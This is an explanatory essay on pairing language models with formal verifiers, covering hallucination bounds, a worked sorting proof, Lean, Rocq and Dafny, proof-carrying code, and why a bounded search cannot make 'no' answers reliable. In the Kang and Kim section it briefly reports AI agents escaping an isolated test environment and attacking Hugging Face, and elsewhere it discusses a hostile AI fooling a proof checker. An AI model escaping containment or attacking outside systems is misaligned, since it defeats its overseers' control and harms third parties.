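# Language-model generation paired with formal verification: what checking secures and where it stops

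## Language models that propose and formal verifiers that check

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to continue any text it receives. Given a request for a computer program, a mathematical proof or a plan, it writes one, which may be right or wrong. A formal verifier is an older kind of program. Its user supplies a specification, which states in a formal language what an output must satisfy, and the verifier accepts an output only if there is a proof that it meets the specification. When people pair the two, the language model is the generator. It proposes candidates, many of them wrong, and the verifier accepts only those with a proof. People hope that they then won't have to read the candidates the verifier rejects.

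### Why a fluent answer may be wrong

Training teaches a model which texts are likely, and a likely text can be false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into an inequality. Take all the plausible strings a model might produce and divide them into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. The share of errors in what the model generates after its initial training, err, then obeys

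err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_iiv is the error rate from using the model's probabilities to classify strings as valid or invalid, on an equal mixture of the two, and δ measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small at this stage. For example, a question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and err_iiv is large where the training text holds no pattern to learn from. The model must then err often, even if every sentence in its training data was true. Later training could teach it to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing.

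In their analysis, generating valid strings is at least as hard as deciding whether a string is valid. This hints at a remedy, because a formal verifier answers a version of that question by proof rather than statistics.

A model's stated confidence is not a substitute for formal verification. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. An audit left 87 well-posed problems that were still open when the model made its forecasts. The mean stated probability was 0.617, far above the model's success rate of 0.103 (nine of the 87 problems). The forecasts were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems, since a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly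 chosen failure about 71% of the time.

Open conjectures are an extreme case, and a model that picks its own targets may be especially prone to optimism. On more ordinary questions, overconfidence is common but not universal. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that an OpenAI model stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while an Anthropic model was close to calibrated when the source material was clean. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models and found two that were better calibrated than its human tester. Even perfect calibration would not remove the need for checking. Of a hundred answers given with 98% confidence, about two would still be wrong, and the stated confidence would not identify them.

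### A sorting function, from specification to proof

Sorting a list of numbers is a small enough example to follow through every step. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook Software Foundations, which covers machine-checked proof, specifies that for every input list, the output must be ordered and must be a permutation of the input, meaning that it has the same elements, each the same number of times. A list is ordered if it is empty, if it has one element, or if it begins with x and then y, where x ≤ y and the part from y onwards is ordered.

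Both conditions are necessary. *Insertion sort exercise* (Appel, 2013) has students write a "sort" that overwrites the whole array with zeros, then prove that it meets the ordering condition. The proof succeeds because an array of zeros is in order.

Now suppose a generator proposes the following candidate, where h : t stands for a list with first element h and remainder t.

```
sort([])         = []
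sort(h : t)      = insert(h, sort(t))

insert(i, [])    = [i]
insert(i, h : t) = i : h : t           if i < h
                   h : t               if i = h
                   h : insert(i, t)    if i > h
```

The function sorts the rest of the list and then inserts the first element. A programmer tests it on [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and the empty list, and it sorts all three correctly. But it returns [7] for [7, 7], because the middle line discards a number that is already in the list. The textbook includes a longer test with repeated numbers (the first eleven digits of π) that would have exposed this, but the programmer has to think of such a test.

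A formal verifier works from the code and the specification, without running sample inputs. To show that `sort` returns a permutation, it must show that `insert(i, l)` is always a permutation of `i : l`, checking each branch separately. In the middle branch, this requires `h : t` to be a permutation of `i : h : t`. The second list is one element longer than the first, so the claim is false and cannot be proved. The verifier rejects the candidate, and an automatic verifier also reports which condition failed and where.

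The corrected candidate merges the first two branches into one. It returns i : h : t if i ≤ h, and h : insert(i, t) otherwise. Its proof is short, and both halves use induction, which means proving the claim for the empty list and then for a longer list, assuming it holds for the shorter one.

The permutation half follows by induction on the list. Inserting i into the empty list gives [i], as required. For a list h : t, if i ≤ h, the result is i : h : t. Otherwise, the result is h : insert(i, t). By the induction hypothesis, insert(i, t) is a permutation of i : t, so the result is a permutation of h : i : t, and swapping the first two elements gives i : h : t.

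To prove the ordering property, assume that the list h : t is in order. If i ≤ h, putting i in front keeps the list in order. If i > h, then insert(i, t) is in order by the induction hypothesis, and its first element is either i or the first element of t. Neither is smaller than h, so the list is still in order with h in front. Since `sort` only inserts elements one by one into a list already in order, both properties hold for its output on lists of any length.

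Real sorting code has failed in the same way. De Gouw and de Boer describe an attempt, begun in 2013, to prove the correctness of TimSort, the default sorting algorithm in Python, Java and Android. The algorithm keeps a record of already sorted stretches and relies on a rule about their lengths. Its code checked the rule only for the last three stretches because its developers believed this guaranteed the rule for all of them. The proof failed because that belief was false. The researchers then built an input that crashed the program. They fixed the code by checking the last four stretches and proved the new version correct, which took more than two million inference steps and thousands of manual ones. By then TimSort had been in use for over a decade and ran on billions of devices.

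### Proof assistants and automatic verifiers

Verification tools differ in who or what finds the proof. In a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, the user writes it, usually as a series of commands called tactics, which do things like start an induction, split the proof into cases or apply a lemma. Tactics may be elaborate and may contain bugs. Rocq Prover's *Core language* explains that this is tolerable because tactics only assemble a "proof term", a complete proof in a minimal core language, and a separate component called the kernel checks that term against the theorem. The kernel alone decides what counts as proved. Lean has the same design, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that a proof may therefore come from an arbitrarily complex program that nobody has to trust, since the program must still produce a term that the kernel accepts. A language model can be that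 program, which is much of the reason proof assistants suit language models so well. The result still depends on the kernel being correct. Kernels have had errors, but a small kernel is easier to get right than a large system.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, instead searches for the proof automatically. The programmer writes ordinary code and attaches preconditions (what must hold before a method runs) and postconditions (what must hold after). Dafny turns these into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. For the sorting function, the user would state the two conditions and perhaps add a few hints. This is far less work when it succeeds, but the user may not know why it failed when it doesn't. According to Dafny's beginner's guide, an error can mean either that the code does not match the specification or that the tool was not "clever" enough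 to find the proof, and it can be difficult to tell which.

In one of the guide's examples, a method Abs computes the absolute value of a number, and its only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. Another method calls Abs(3) and asserts that the answer is 3. Dafny rejects this true assertion because it checks a call using only the called method's postcondition, not the code inside, and "at least zero" does not imply "equal to 3". A fuller postcondition fixes the problem.

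A verifier is sound if it never accepts an output that fails the specification, and complete if it accepts every output that meets it. Designers of these tools insist on soundness and give up completeness. In the Abs example, the verifier rejected a correct program, which means extra work for someone, but accepting the list-shortening sort would have defeated the purpose of verification. A set of tests is a verifier in the loose sense, though not a formal one, and the three tests above were unsound.

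### The loop

A rejection can help the generator write a better candidate. Usually, the generator writes a candidate and the verifier checks it. If the verifier rejects it, the surrounding software adds the error message to the generator's next prompt, and the generator tries again until a candidate passes or the budget runs out. For the sorting function, the message would be that the permutation condition may fail in the branch where i = h, which is almost all the information a capable model needs to fix the code.

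The quality of the error message therefore matters, but some mistakes produce no message. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*, propose feeding a solver's error messages back to the model, whether they concern syntax, logical inconsistency or a search that takes too long. In their example, the model schedules a meeting for three people by translating their free days into formulas for the solver Z3. Its first attempt records that David is free on Monday or Tuesday but omits that he is busy on the other days. The formulas are consistent, so Z3 could return Wednesday, when David cannot come, without raising an error. To catch this, Zhang and colleagues have to compare the formulas with the original English using tests and other language models, which cannot prove that the two match.

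Generate-and-test predates language models and is among the first methods in AI. DENDRAL, a Stanford program begun in the 1960s, proposed molecular structures and tested them against laboratory measurements. A closer ancestor of the current loop is counterexample-guided synthesis, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed in the 2000s for writing small programs automatically. A solver proposes a program that is right on every input collected so far, and a verifier looks for an input on which it goes wrong. That input, say [7, 7], is added to the collection, and the solver proposes again. Each new program must handle every past counterexample, so the solver cannot make the same mistake twice. A language model may repeat an error even after reading the error message, or repair one branch and break another, but it can propose programs and proofs much larger than the older solvers could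 search for.

### Intersymbolic AI

This loop belongs to a wider family that André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, calls intersymbolic AI in his paper *Intersymbolic AI* (2024). He defines it as the combination of symbolic AI, whose building blocks have meaning of their own, with subsymbolic AI, which has an effect as a whole although its "individual building blocks escape meaning". His standard examples are logic, planning and game-playing by search for symbolic AI, and neural networks and reinforcement learning for subsymbolic AI.

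Platzer illustrates the difference between symbolic and subsymbolic methods with an example about rain. If rain makes the road wet, and the road is not wet, then it is not raining. Every symbol in that inference has a meaning, and anyone can check that the conclusion follows. A neural network is better at judging whether the road in a camera image is wet, but nobody could say what one weight in the middle of the network means. In his account, symbolic methods reason correctly, but people must first formalize the problem, and the search for proofs scales badly. Subsymbolic methods learn without explicit programming and improve with more computation, but it is hard to know whether a particular answer is right. He calls it naive to expect the strengths simply to add up and the weaknesses to cancel, and asks for careful combinations.

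A language model paired with a formal verifier fits the definition well because the generator is subsymbolic and the specification, proof and kernel are symbolic. Platzer's 2024 list of seven combinations does not include this pairing. Several of the seven concern the control of vehicles and other physical systems, and those closest to this pairing use learned networks to guide the search for proofs.

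The older word for such mixtures is "neurosymbolic". Platzer cites neurosymbolic work as a forerunner but wants a broader term, since some of his subsymbolic parts are numerical methods with no neural network. The two terms overlap heavily in practice. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines neurosymbolic AI as methods that combine symbolic and subsymbolic techniques, which is nearly Platzer's own wording. The new term, "intersymbolic AI", has caught on mainly among researchers in formal methods, the field that builds verifiers. Platzer presented it in a keynote at the 2024 meeting of ISoLA, a formal methods conference series. The 2025 meeting held a two-day track on it, and the 2026 programme has a successor track. Introducing the 2025 track in *Formal Methods for Intersymbolic AI*, its organizers ter Beek, Dubslaff and Schaefer describe neurosymbolic AI as probably the most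 established instance of the idea and leave open whether any general method exists for getting the benefits of both sides.

Platzer's list also includes verifying a neural network itself, which is easy to confuse with checking a model's outputs. Such a proof is about the function that the network's weights compute. One might prove, for instance, that a network steering a vehicle never gives an unsafe command for any sensor reading within a stated range. The loop above checks only the programs that the generator writes, without examining its weights. When the verifier accepts the corrected sorting function, the guarantee covers every list given to that function, but not the next program the same model writes.

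## The argument that checked outputs need not be read

Once a verifier has accepted the corrected sorting function, a programmer can use it without reading the code. The same reasoning would let a company run a million lines of generated code that no employee has looked at, or let mathematicians accept a proof too long for anyone to finish. It has five premises:

1. The output can take a form that a machine can check. Programs, formal proofs and plans with precisely defined actions qualify. Most essays and most advice do not, because nobody can state formally what makes them good.
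2. The verifier is sound, so it never accepts an output that fails the specification.
3. The specification says what people want.
4. Checking costs less than human reading, counting both the machine time and the human work of reading the specification.
5. The generator produces an acceptable candidate often enough that people get one before their time or money runs out.

If all five hold, people need to inspect the specification and the verifier, but not the candidates. If the generator is too weak or the checking too expensive, people waste money and know it. An unsound verifier or a wrong specification is worse, because people then rely on a bad output that they believe is good.

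Mathematicians recently used this argument to accept a proof that nobody had time to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the language model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. At five seconds a line, a person working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need almost twelve years to read it. The users and developers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the grounds, none of which required anyone to follow the proof itself. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several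 proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

### Why the generator need not be trustworthy

Soundness covers every possible input, including one written to deceive the verifier, so the origin of a candidate makes no difference. Let p be the success probability, the chance that one candidate is correct, and f the false acceptance rate, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. If f is zero, every accepted candidate is correct, whether p is 0.9 or 0.0001. A better generator shortens the wait for a correct candidate, but it does not change what the generator and verifier could settle given unlimited time.

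In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, the blogger sunshowers (2026) answers people who doubted the Riemann proof because it was too long to read. According to sunshowers, a person has to believe that the formal system is sound, meaning that whatever it accepts is true if its axioms are, and that the program implementing it is correct. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) draw a parallel with cryptography, where a verifier checks a certificate from a prover who may be lying.

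This works only if the generator has no influence over the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a checked result to mean what it seems to mean. A generator that also writes the specification, or can alter the verifier, is part of that base. Lean files can also run code when someone compiles them, so a malicious file could in principle tamper with the check. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran their final checks on an export file that holds the proof only as data.

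This reasoning isn't specific to language models. In an interview with Kamburjan (2023), published as *On The Relationship of AI And Programs*, Platzer argued that a program needs justification just as much whether a person or a model wrote it, and that the need is only easier to see when a model did. He was disagreeing with the common claim that verification matters more now that models write programs. The one difference he allows is deliberate intent, since a human programmer has at least convinced herself informally that the program is right. That conviction is weak evidence, because the developers of TimSort had also convinced themselves of the rule that turned out to be false. Language models have mainly increased the amount of code written without even this informal justification.

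### Proof-carrying code and small checkers

In the 1990s, the untrusted programs came from strangers on the network. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted an operating system to run other people's programs inside its own protected memory, where a faulty program could corrupt everything. ("Kernel" here means the core of an operating system, not of a proof assistant.) One existing defence checked each risky operation as the program ran, which was slow. Another used a cryptographic signature to show who had made the program. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula calls signatures weak because even trusted people make errors and occasionally act maliciously.

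Their alternative was to make the supplier send a proof with the program. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and a fixed procedure turns any program into a logical formula that is provable only if the program obeys the policy. The supplier has to find the proof. The operating system recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the proof proves it.

One of Necula and Lee's examples is a table entry with two parts, a tag and a data word. A visiting program may read both, but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. In simplified notation, the operating system guarantees

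read(tag) ∧ read(data) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ write(data))

where ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies", and write(data) means that writing the data word is safe. Suppose a program writes the data word straight away. Its formula is write(data), which does not follow from the guarantee, so no proof exists. A program that reads the tag first and skips the write when the tag is zero has the formula read(tag) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ write(data)), which follows immediately.

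If someone alters the program in transit, the formula changes and the old proof will normally no longer prove it. Tampering can go undetected only if the altered program still has a valid proof, in which case the program still obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages to pass on. Each proof needed checking only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran without further checks and faster than those made by rival methods. The trusted part could be very small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a later system whose whole trusted base is under 2,700 lines of code. The packet filters had no loops, and a program could prove them safe automatically, but Necula and Lee named proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. Language models now do much of the proof generation.

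The idea that a small program should be able to check a large proof is older still, going back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system dates from 1968. Barendregt and Wiedijk explain in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that a proof may take up several megabytes, but the checking program only has to check that each step follows one of a few logical rules. The program can therefore be short enough for a mathematician to inspect, and anyone who distrusts it can use another. They call this the de Bruijn criterion.

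*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares the de Bruijn criterion with a design from the 1970s in which only a few trusted functions inside the proof assistant can create a theorem, so the system need not store the whole proof. Both designs confine trust to a small core. With an unreliable generator, though, a stored proof is an advantage, because people who doubt the first checker can run a second. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, says in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) that two of the outside checkers for Lean have themselves been formally verified.

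### Language models with external critics

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) made the same argument for language models that write plans. In an LLM-Modulo framework, the model proposes plans in a loop, and external critics examine each one. "Hard" critics test correctness, for instance whether the conditions for each action hold when it is taken. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style, and may be language models themselves. A plan leaves the loop only when every hard critic accepts it. The system's soundness therefore comes from the hard critics, while its completeness depends on whether the model can generate the right candidates.

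In Blocks World, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks, feedback from a plan checker called VAL brought the success rate to 82% within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, the success rate reached only about 10%. Current models are far stronger, and these scores are now of historical interest. But although far fewer plans passed in the disguised version, those that did were just as correct, by VAL's model of the puzzle, as those that passed in the ordinary one.

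Kambhampati and colleagues also showed why the critic should be external. They had GPT-4 colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour, and then criticize its own answers. Self-criticism gave worse results than accepting the first answer, because the model failed to recognize correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

In the framework, experts help describe the available actions once per domain, and users help complete the specification once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the rest of the process, partly because correcting plan after plan would take too much of their time and partly because someone who keeps prompting the model may unwittingly steer it to the answer. The claim in the paper's title that language models cannot plan has held up poorly, but the argument for sound critics does not depend on it.

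### Hard to find, easy to check

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its most ambitious form in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They start from the fact that a proof is a string of symbols. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so finding a proof can be extremely hard, but recognizing one is easy. In Metamath, a minimal proof language, a 300-line Python program can check proofs in standard set theory in time proportional to their length.

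They expected AI to be good at searching for proofs, partly because it can split a problem into steps. If finding a proof of length n means going through 2ⁿ strings, a proof of length 40 requires about a trillion, while two separate proofs of length 20 require about two million in total. A language model that guesses a useful halfway point saves nearly all the work, and a wrong guess wastes only the time spent on it.

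Tegmark and Omohundro write that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." They also want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. They apply this even to AI systems that are more intelligent than people and possibly hostile to them, arguing that no amount of intelligence makes a false theorem provable. This is mathematically right if the axioms are consistent, and it is why a proof is worth having even from a source whose intentions nobody knows. A hostile system might still fool a particular checker, because a checker is a program and may have bugs, which is why they emphasize making it tiny.

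Two years later, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) made a more everyday case in *Prediction*, starting with the cost of proofs. As of 2009, the operating-system core seL4 had 8,700 lines of code, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day of skilled work for each line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would. Kleppmann expected language models to change that, and thought them especially suited to writing proofs because an invented proof does no harm if the checker rejects it. People could then stop reading generated code, just as they no longer read the machine code that compilers produce.

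Much of the forecast has come true. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) finds it hard to deny that AI has made formal verification mainstream, and mentions one project for which Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq. But Keles is not reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people mean many different things by the phrase and such systems can still have bugs.

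The comparison with compilers is also a little generous, because source code fixes what the program will compute, while a specification usually fixes less. The earlier method, for example, was specified only to return a result of at least zero. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty moves to the specification, but regards this as progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

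### How much reading it saves

Suppose one candidate in 100 is right and a person needs 30 minutes to judge each. On average, the person goes through 100 candidates to find a right one, which takes 50 hours. With a verifier, the person reads a one-page specification once. Even if that takes four hours because every symbol matters, it is less than a tenth of the time. At a minute each, the verifier can check 100 candidates unattended in under two hours.

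The 50-hour figure is also based on a reader who makes no mistakes. A reader who approves just 2% of the wrong candidates will approve about two wrong ones for every right one.

The advantage can disappear with other numbers. If half the candidates are right, the person reads two on average, which takes an hour, and the specification might take longer. The method is usually worthwhile because the candidates are long. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay from Stanford, has a person check the short, readable end of an argument and a formal system check the long, mechanical end.

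In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Louadi (2026) compared the size of the proofs with the size of the statements people had to read for ten results in mathematics and computer science that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs totaled 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements included 218 definitions written for these results, which are harder to trust than a vetted library and which only experts can judge.

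The part left for humans to check can be much larger. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement take up around 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in this respect, because its statement was already in Mathlib.

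Machine time is rarely the obstacle, though it isn't negligible. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he compiled it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking an exported proof can be quick. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker checked the whole Riemann proof in under 28 minutes.

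### What people lose when they stop reading

Some mathematicians and computer scientists object that people who stop reading proofs and programs will stop understanding them. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a version of this objection in 1979. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read, criticize, generalize and use it. DeMillo and Lipton returned to the theme in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in one day in October 2026, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. They call the release industrial pollution because it uses up the limited human attention that the social process depends on.

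If attention is scarce, formal verification is partly a way to save it, since no referee has to establish that each step of a checked proof is valid. According to Buzzard, around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and the three that OpenAI had retracted by mid-November, all because of a sign error, were among those without it. Three cases prove little, but they fit what one would expect. DeMillo and Lipton's argument is stronger on significance, because no verifier can identify which of the 722 results are worth a mathematician's time.

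Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, makes a more personal objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and does not count them as known until he has studied them and convinced himself. He argues that doubting a claim and testing it trains one's intuition. In an example he borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, someone tests the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points by trying to picture a third. Failing to do so both convinces them and sharpens their mental picture of lines and circles. After years of this, experienced mathematicians can reach by intuition in one conversation what takes others months. Lean can do the checking instead, but that does not improve the user's intuition. Barendregt and Wiedijk found when using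 proof assistants themselves that one can finish a proof before understanding it, which they compare to stepping up onto a stair that isn't there.

The objection about authority is weaker than it sounds. Most mathematicians never followed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in detail, as Barendregt and Wiedijk point out, and relied on twelve specialist referees. Trusting Lean at least means trusting a procedure that anyone with a large enough computer can repeat.

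The better reply is that correctness and understanding are separate goods. For sunshowers, the whole purpose of a formal system is to separate them, so that people can know a statement is true without understanding why. The post suggests keeping the word "proof" for something a person can comprehend and calling the machine-checked object a "certificate". It grants that understanding produces new ideas as a certificate does not, and that people are still working to understand the Riemann certificate. This answers anyone who thinks a proof may well be false because nobody has read it, but it does not lessen Friedman's loss.

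How much the loss matters depends on what the result is for. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) recounts a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao about a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate and has passed its clinical trials, although no human understands how the AI found it. Critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would obviously take it. Most people would too. But a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem holds still has to work that out after the proof has been certified.

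The separation is less clean in software. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that AI agents leave a gap in people's understanding of the programs the agents write, and sees this as one reason for the new interest in verification. But reading code also catches errors in the specification. Anyone who read the zero-filling "sort" would see at once that something was wrong, although it provably meets the ordering condition. People who stop reading candidates lose this accidental safeguard and have to read specifications more carefully to compensate.

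### Where the argument is weakest

The case for low-effort checking is strong wherever candidates are long and their specifications are short. The soundness of established proof assistants is nearly as secure, though less so than a few years ago. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, once AI became good at looking for them. Developers responded with additional independent checkers and with checkers that have correctness proofs. Where the "verifier" is a set of tests or another language model, soundness is an open question at best.

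How often the generator succeeds varies enormously by task, and nobody can be sure in advance that it will succeed often enough. A model may fix a sorting function on the second attempt and never settle an open conjecture. A low success rate means more attempts, which limits how widely people can use the method, but it gives no reason to doubt the outputs that pass the check. Requiring outputs to be in a checkable form is more restrictive, since it excludes most of what people ask language models to write.

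The most doubtful premise is that the specification captures what people want. What people want is not a formula, so no proof can establish that a formula captures it. Anyone who looks can easily find some mismatches. Of the roughly 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. The verifier can still accept every line of that code, so a reader who sees only that a proof "was checked in Lean" will wrongly believe that the main theorem was checked.

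## What acceptance, rejection and a failed search establish

When a sound verifier accepts a candidate, the candidate meets the specification. Acceptance also proves that the problem has a solution, which may have been in doubt.

A rejection is conclusive when it comes with a counterexample. For example, the input [7, 7] shows that the list-shortening sort is wrong. Without a counterexample, a rejection can prove much less, and may only mean that the verifier has no proof yet. Dafny rejected the true claim that Abs(3) equals 3, and when Lean's kernel rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true and have a different proof.

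A search that ends with nothing accepted establishes only that the candidates tried did not pass. ChatGPT's failure on 78 of the open problems in the trial described earlier does not show that those problems are unsolvable.

### One example or every case

A single example is enough to establish some claims. A proof of a sentence establishes that the sentence is provable, and an input that crashes a program establishes that the program can crash. But the claim that a program never crashes covers every input and every number of steps, so even a million runs without a crash do not establish it.

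Logicians label these claims Σ₁ (Sigma-1) and Π₁ (Pi-1). Let R(a, w) be a check that a computer can always finish, where a is a problem and w is a candidate answer. Then

Sigma-1: ∃w R(a, w), meaning that at least one w passes the check

Pi-1: ∀w R(a, w), meaning that every w passes the check

Sigma stands for "sum" and Pi for "product", because "at least one" works like an endless "or" and "every" works like an endless "and". Denying a claim of one kind gives a claim of the other. "This sentence has no proof" is Pi-1 because it means that every possible text fails to prove it.

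In *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim (2026) use the distinction to compare two events at OpenAI. In July 2026, a large group of the company's AI agents escaped an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, the company released its 722 mathematical manuscripts, after giving a model about 4,000 problems. Kang and Kim argue that both systems ran the same loop, in which a model proposed exploits or proofs and a mechanical check settled each one.

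The two cases differed in the kind of claim OpenAI wanted to be true. It wanted the Pi-1 claim that nothing could escape from the test environment, and a single escape refuted it. In October it wanted Sigma-1 claims that certain theorems have proofs, and a single proof is enough to establish each of those. A failed search also does much less harm in mathematics, where it wastes computing time, than in security, where a defender who has failed to find an exploit may go on to rely on there being none.

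A theorem can itself be a claim about every case. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is Pi-1, while "Goldbach's conjecture has a proof" is Sigma-1. The Riemann hypothesis is also equivalent to a Pi-1 claim. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) mentions that researchers have encoded the hypothesis in a Turing machine, a very simple idealized computer, with 744 states that halts only if the hypothesis is false. Watching the machine run could never show that it runs forever, but the Lean proof of November 2026 implies that it does, so a finite object that a computer can check settled infinitely many cases.

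### Why a better generator does not make "no" reliable

A model trained on every proof ever written would rarely miss a proof that exists, so its failures might seem to mean something. Kang and Kim's main theorem, which they call Proposer Independence, limits how far this can go. ("Proposer" is their word for the generator.)

They model the loop as follows. For a problem a, the generator's k-th candidate is π(a, k), and the budget b(a) is the number of candidates it may try. The loop checks the candidates in order. It answers "yes" at the first one that passes and "no" if the budget runs out. Both π and b must be computable, which means that some program can always work them out in finite time. The theorem has four parts:

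- (a) With a budget, the loop always stops. Without one, it may not.
- (b) A "yes" is always right, and the accepted candidate is the evidence for it.
- (c) If no algorithm can decide which problems have solutions, the loop with a budget wrongly answers "no" on infinitely many problems that do have one.
- (d) Without a budget, and with a generator that eventually proposes every possible candidate, the loop finds a solution whenever there is one and runs forever when there is none.

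Part (b) is why a candidate's origin does not matter. Part (c) applies to both events above. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. It follows that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has an exploit, if escape is possible at all and running some harmless computation first does not prevent it. Alonzo Church proved in the same year that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether it has a proof.

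To prove part (c), suppose the loop gave a wrong "no" on only finitely many problems. Someone could then put those problems in a table and have the loop check it first, answering "yes" to any problem it finds there. The amended loop would always stop and always answer correctly, so it would decide which problems have solutions, which by assumption no algorithm can do. Nobody has to know what is in the table, because the contradiction requires only that the table exists.

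The argument requires only that the generator be computable, and a language model is computable once its random seed is fixed. The theorem therefore applies to the best possible model as well as to a program that lists all strings in alphabetical order.

Part (d) does require the generator to try every candidate eventually. Any generator can do this by taking every second candidate from the alphabetical list. That guarantees success in principle, but reaching a solution of substantial length through the list would take longer than the age of the universe.

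A "no" answer can be reliable when there are finitely many possibilities and a search tries them all. For example, there are 3²⁰ ways, about 3.5 billion, to colour a network of 20 points with three colours, and a computer can check every one. Such problems are decidable, so part (c) does not apply to them.

Part (c) is probably not much cause for worry. A loop that fails on infinitely many solvable problems could still fail on only one in a trillion, and a better generator solves more problems within the same budget. The loop can also avoid a wrong "no" by returning "unknown" when the budget runs out.

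Tools that check whether programs terminate already answer "unknown" when they cannot decide, and their main competition scores that above a wrong answer. A tool gets two points for correctly reporting that a program always terminates, none for "unknown", and minus 32 for reporting that a program terminates when it may run forever. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave the competition's 2,328 C programs from 2025 to language models that are now more than a year old. When they took ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" unless the verdicts agreed, GPT-5 scored 3,520 points, which would have placed it second among the specialized tools. The same rule raised the score of Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, from 225 points to 2,895.

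Agreement among ten answers is not a proof. For a program that may run forever, the models also had to describe an infinite run that a separate tool could confirm. GPT-5 gave a valid description with only 41.4% of its correct verdicts that a program may run forever.

### Why passed tests do not add up to a proof

A test examines only one of the cases that a safety claim covers. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

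Faster computers have not removed the difficulty, because programs have grown too. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding and decoding video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. A line of code can fail in only one situation, and five million runs may not include it.

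In theory, one could check every state of a real computer, since its memory is finite. But n bits of memory have 2ⁿ possible states, so 300 bits (less than 40 bytes) have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

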